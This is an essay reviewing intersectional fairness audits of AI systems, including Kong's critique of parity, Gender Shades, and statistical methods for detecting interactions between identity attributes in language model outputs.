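The right scale depends on the purpose. The additive scale measures effects in numbers of people, so it suits an auditor who wants to know how many interviews a group has lost. The multiplicative scale matches the 80% rule and the log-ratio. Anyone who claims that a firm's treatment of Black women is "more than the sum" needs to specify what they are adding.

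The counterexample avoids this ambiguity. Being a man raises a Black applicant's chance from 25% to 75% and lowers a white applicant's from 75% to 25%. A change of scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones cannot make a rise equal to a fall. The same holds for any disparity that two separate tests miss completely when sex and race are independent, because the gaps within the two races must then point in opposite directions to cancel out. For these disparities, it makes no difference whether the auditor looks for any gap or only for interaction. The dispute is about firms like A and B, which separate tests already catch.

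Interactions are harder to measure, though. With four groups of equal size and similar rates, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is twice that of the overall gap, so the auditor needs about four times as many applicants to estimate that difference as precisely. This worsens the small-group problem that Himmelreich and colleagues describe.

### Kong's case against parity

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) rejects the assumption that intersectional fairness is about equal rates and makes three objections to it.

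One of Kong's objections is that computer scientists study intersections of attributes, such as race and gender, when intersectionality has always been about intersections of oppression, such as racism and sexism. In Kong's example, from Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence, poverty, child care, biased employers and a lack of translated information combine to make it hard for many women of color to leave an abusive partner. Dividing women into finer categories wouldn't by itself show how these obstacles work together or how to remove them.

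The counterexample partly supports this objection. Black women and white men both have an invitation rate of 25%, so they are equally wronged under a test for equal rates. The same is true under a test for interaction, since both groups are 25 points below what their separate attributes predict. A judgment that the firm's treatment of Black women is worse, because of what else Black women face, has to be based on something other than the rates.

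Kong also argues that parity leads to a dilemma over which groups to protect. If an auditor considers every possible group, she can keep subdividing people without end, and the groups soon become too small to compare. If she stops at groups large enough for reliable statistics, her choice of groups is arbitrary, which was also the problem with testing sex and race alone. Oppression can even determine which groups can be counted. Kong retells an account by Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary person, of going through airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the machine raises an alarm either way. If the system records only two genders, auditors can't compare false-alarm rates for nonbinary passengers.

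The last objection is that equal rates can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy PhD program in the US. Equal rates might mean admitting ten of the men and one of the women. By one estimate, only about 40 Black women had earned a philosophy doctorate in the US by 2016. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two or all three of the women, to counteract the conditions that have kept Black women out of the field.

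Kong answers the objection that ending oppression is not researchers' job by arguing that algorithms already affect who goes to prison or gets a loan, and that researchers can share the work with other disciplines and the communities affected. A stronger objection to Kong is that a gap in rates can be evidence of injustice without being the definition of it. Kong's own case against face-analysis software starts from a comparison of error rates across intersections, and Kong accepts that equalizing rates across intersections is a step forward. Parity requires choosing groups, but studying structures of oppression also requires choosing which structures to study. An auditor can at least publish her list of groups so that others can challenge it.

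The admissions example is harder to answer. If the program admits two of the three Black women and ten of the 30 white men, the ratio of the admission rates is 0.5, and the program fails the 80% rule. Kong would consider this decision fairer, even though it would do worse on a parity test. Three applicants are too few for the statistics to mean much, but the disagreement would remain with 3,000, because it is about what a fair program owes to people its field has excluded.

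### Gender Shades and later audits of face analysis

The best-known intersectional audit in AI is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. According to Kong, the error rates across the three systems were 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women, 1.7% to 7.1% for white women and 0.7% to 12.0% for Black men. They were below 1% for white men. (Buolamwini and Gebru actually sorted the faces by skin tone.)

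The three systems in *Gender Shades*, which people often cite alongside the exclusive-or example, would have failed separate tests for gender and skin type. All three made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on people with darker skin than on people with lighter skin. The ranges allow a rough estimate of these gaps. If the four groups were the same size, the average error rate was at least 11% for women and at most about 6.5% for men. It was at least 10% for people with darker skin and at most about 4% for people with lighter skin.

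There was also an interaction, at least on the additive scale. In all three systems, the error rate for Black women was higher than the sum of the rates for white women and Black men. The highest rates for those two groups add up to 19.1%, while the lowest rate for Black women was 20.8%. The multiplicative scale isn't much use here because at least one system made no errors on white men, so its error rates for other groups can't be expressed as multiples of that rate.

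The intersectional comparison added information about how large the problem was and whom it affected. If the two groups were the same size, error rates of 20.8% for Black women and 1.7% for white women would average about 11% for women overall, which overstates the problem for white women and understates it by about half for Black women. Kong traces the errors to training images that were mostly of white people and men.

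Recent audits of face analysis divide people into finer groups. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) defined groups by combining race, age and other personal attributes with features of the photograph, such as lighting, blur and accessories. They trained two standard kinds of image classifier to recognize gender on three public datasets. Accuracy for the worst group was up to 26.43 points below overall accuracy. They also tried several ways to reduce the gaps, such as showing the model more examples from rare groups, but none worked consistently across datasets and models.

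That audit found groups whose gaps would be understated by a comparison by race or gender alone. But a large gap for, say, older Black people in dark photographs isn't necessarily an interaction. Dark photographs may be harder to classify whoever is in them, so some of the gap could come from lighting alone. Aslam and colleagues compare each group's accuracy with the overall accuracy, not with the accuracy we would expect from its features taken separately.

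### How audits of hiring models define a combination

An auditor can give a language model the same task many times and change only the identity of the person in it. Recent audits have done this for hiring, but most don't test whether the combined effect of two identities equals the sum of their separate effects.

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines disability bias in hiring scenarios written by language models. According to Rahul and colleagues, it counts a combination of identities as intersectional if adding a second identity moves the model's answers further than the first did alone. As described, this test doesn't compare the combination with an additive prediction. Neither does *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), which changes candidates' identities to study cultural bias in how models evaluate them.

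A result of this kind can't show that the model would have passed separate tests for each attribute. Suppose a model rates a disabled candidate two points lower than other candidates, and a disabled candidate from a lower caste three points lower. The extra point might be a caste penalty that the model also applies to candidates without a disability, in which case a test of caste alone would detect it.

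Rahul and colleagues tested the *ABLEIST* rule on synthetic data. It flagged an interaction in every dataset that contained none. When they planted real interactions, only about 1% of the combinations it flagged were correct. A flag from the rule is therefore poor evidence of interaction. These results don't refute *ABLEIST*'s findings about how models treat disabled candidates, because the synthetic data were personality ratings, not hiring scenarios.

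### Testing 738 combinations in 13 models

To separate interaction from addition, Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion, and caste or community. They assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to fit caste, so the audit is close to a direct test of whether independent attributes guarantee a fair classifier. In a real population, poor people may also be older or belong to particular castes, so a gap for one attribute can reflect another. In this sample, that can happen only by chance, except between religion and caste.

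Each fictional person appeared in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry. The models then answered 82 questionnaire items about each person, one at a time, such as how much they agreed that "This person is the life of the party". Most of the analysis uses nine scores that combine these answers, including extraversion, anxiety and depression. Rahul and colleagues tested every pair of attribute values shared by at least 50 people, except pairs of caste and religion, which left 738 pairs.

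They compared two ways to decide whether a pair of attributes is intersectional. The common rule flags a pair if its average scores are further from the population's average than those of either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If these effects simply add, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the baseline, further than either effect alone would put her. The common rule would therefore flag the pair even though the two attributes don't interact.

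The rule works in the counterexample because the separate effects there are zero, so any gap between a combined group's rate and the overall rate must come from interaction. It fails at firm A, where women and Black applicants are each 10 points below the overall rate of 40% and Black women are 20 points below it. The rule flags Black women even though their disadvantage is purely additive.

The rule can also miss real interactions. If one attribute raises a score and the other lowers it, people with both attributes may score close to average even when their score is far from what would be expected from the two effects separately.

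Rahul and colleagues' alternative starts with a linear regression without interaction terms, which predicts a person's score as the sum of the separate effects of their six attribute values. They then measure how far the average scores of each pair are from the average prediction, and call this the additive residual distance.

Some distance will appear by chance, so an audit also needs to estimate what the data would look like without interaction. Audits often do this by shuffling identity labels among people, but shuffling removes the separate effects along with the interaction, so it tests only whether identity matters at all. Rahul and colleagues instead keep each person's prediction from the separate effects and randomly flip the sign of what is left over. If a pair has a real interaction, its members' leftovers mostly have the same sign, so random flips make them cancel while leaving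 the separate effects unchanged. The researchers repeat this 2,000 times, each time recording the largest standardized distance among the 738 pairs. A pair in the real data counts as an interaction only if its standardized distance exceeds 95% of those maxima, which is meant to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

They tested both methods on 150 synthetic datasets that kept the models' separate effects but contained no interaction, and then on data with added interactions. In the table, "improved common rule" means the common rule with random sign flips instead of shuffling.

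| | False flags per dataset | Datasets with any false flag | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 100% | 48% |
| Improved common rule | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% |
| Additive residual distance | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% |

The sign flips remove nearly all the false alarms, but the common rule still misses two-thirds of the planted interactions. It does about as well as the new method when an interaction pushes a group further in the direction its separate effects already push it. When small interactions move the group at a right angle to that direction, for example by changing extraversion when the separate effects change only anxiety, the common rule finds none of them and the new method finds 53%.

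The 84% probably overstates the method's performance, as Rahul and colleagues acknowledge. They copied the planted pattern from interactions that the method had already found in real answers, so it was a pattern the method detects well.

### What the audit found

Rahul and colleagues then tested the real answers of 13 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families. On average per model, the common rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 of 738 pairs (7.1%), and their own method flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about nine pairs were flagged by both. The same rule flagged 66 pairs on synthetic data with no interaction, so the 52 flags are very weak evidence of interaction.

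Many of the interactions that remained were between gender identity and sexual orientation. This pairing produced the most flags in every model and a third of all flags, although it made up under 2% of the pairs tested. Being transgender interacted with being queer, and with being heterosexual, in all 13 models. For example, the models described queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The shifts on individual scores were small. A typical model rated queer transgender people's anxiety 0.28 points lower than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21.

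To check that the labels caused these effects, the researchers changed neither label, each label alone, or both for the same fictional person. Because everything else stayed fixed, any difference between the combined effect and the sum of the single effects must come from the two labels. For comparison, they also tested two small changes that they didn't expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class.

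Changing a heterosexual man to a queer transgender person gave an interaction about five times as large as the yardstick, and the interaction exceeded the yardstick in all 13 models. Changing a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit, from the top of the caste hierarchy to the bottom, gave a similarly large interaction in most models and exceeded the yardstick in 12 of the 13. The main audit had missed the interaction between caste and class because too few of its 10,000 people belonged to each combination. An auditor who suspects an interaction in a particular small group can therefore learn more by changing labels than by collecting a bigger random sample, at least when she controls what the model reads.

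This is strong evidence that a model can treat independent attributes jointly. The attributes also had effects of their own, which were large enough to set off dozens of false alarms in the synthetic data. The models would therefore have failed separate tests, but those tests would have missed the interactions.

The results also have limits, most of which Rahul and colleagues measured themselves.

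- **Rounding.** Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction in the same way that a cutoff can. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2, and each of two labels adds 0.2. Either label alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On synthetic answers rounded like this, the method raised false alarms in 20% of datasets, or 40% if one also counts the interactions that rounding itself creates. The other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%.
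- **Wording.** The location of the main interactions was fairly stable when the researchers reworded the prompts, but the direction wasn't. Among 12 models, seven gave queer transgender people less anxiety than predicted under the original wording. Under two new wordings, five did and one did. A claim that two identities make each other worse, or cancel out, shouldn't rest on one prompt.
- **Replication.** When five of the models answered questions about a new sample of 5,000 people, only 52% of the flagged pairs were significant again. The main interactions mostly were.
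- **Harm.** The models guessed at people's personalities and didn't decide anything about them. It isn't obvious that being described as less anxious than expected harms anyone. An employer's model might use such a guess against a candidate or in their favour, and this audit can't show which.

### Adding an attribute to existing test questions

In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when another attribute is added to the people in existing fairness tests. Their benchmark, ComFair, contains 479,066 modified versions of questions from earlier tests. In one question, a woman is good at science and a man wants to leave computer science, and the model has to say who wants to major in a technical subject. The modified version describes them as an Asian woman and an Asian man. The correct answer is still the woman, but one model switched to the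 man.

They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, and adding a word often changed the results. In one task, models had to recognize whether a text was biased. On questions about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.471 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Adding "White" lowered the score to 0.353, and adding "Black" raised it to 0.641. An average can also hide changes in both directions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adding "Black" made a third of its correct answers wrong and corrected almost half of its wrong ones.

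To check whether any extra word would have the same effect, Zhang and colleagues added "standing" in the same position on a different task. Across five models, F1 rose by 0.102 on average with "Black" and 0.025 with "White", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". On average, then, the effect depends on what the word means, although two of the five models hardly reacted to any of the words.

In the text-continuation task, another model, GPT-5.2, scored the outputs for bias. Adding "White" to prompts about gender raised the bias score for all ten models, while adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of the change in 35 of 40 comparisons. A second AI judge agreed in 32 of 40, but in only five of the eight where GPT-5.2 reported less bias. The ranking of the ten models often changed when the questions included more attributes, so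 a buyer looking for the fairest model might pick a different one using ComFair than using a single-attribute test.

Testing each attribute separately would have caught some of these disparities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 0.353 and 0.641 come from the same gender questions with only the race changed, so a comparison by race alone would detect the gap. Qwen3-8B scored 0.891 with "White", with "Black" and with neither, and none of its answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. It would pass a comparison by race on these questions, but so would a model that gave the same answer every time.

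An auditor can't use ComFair to determine whether the attributes interact, because it compares each original question with a version that has something added. If adding "Black" to a question about a woman changes the answer, the word might have the same effect in a question that doesn't mention gender. To find out, the auditor would need four versions of the question: one with neither attribute, one with each attribute alone, and one with both.
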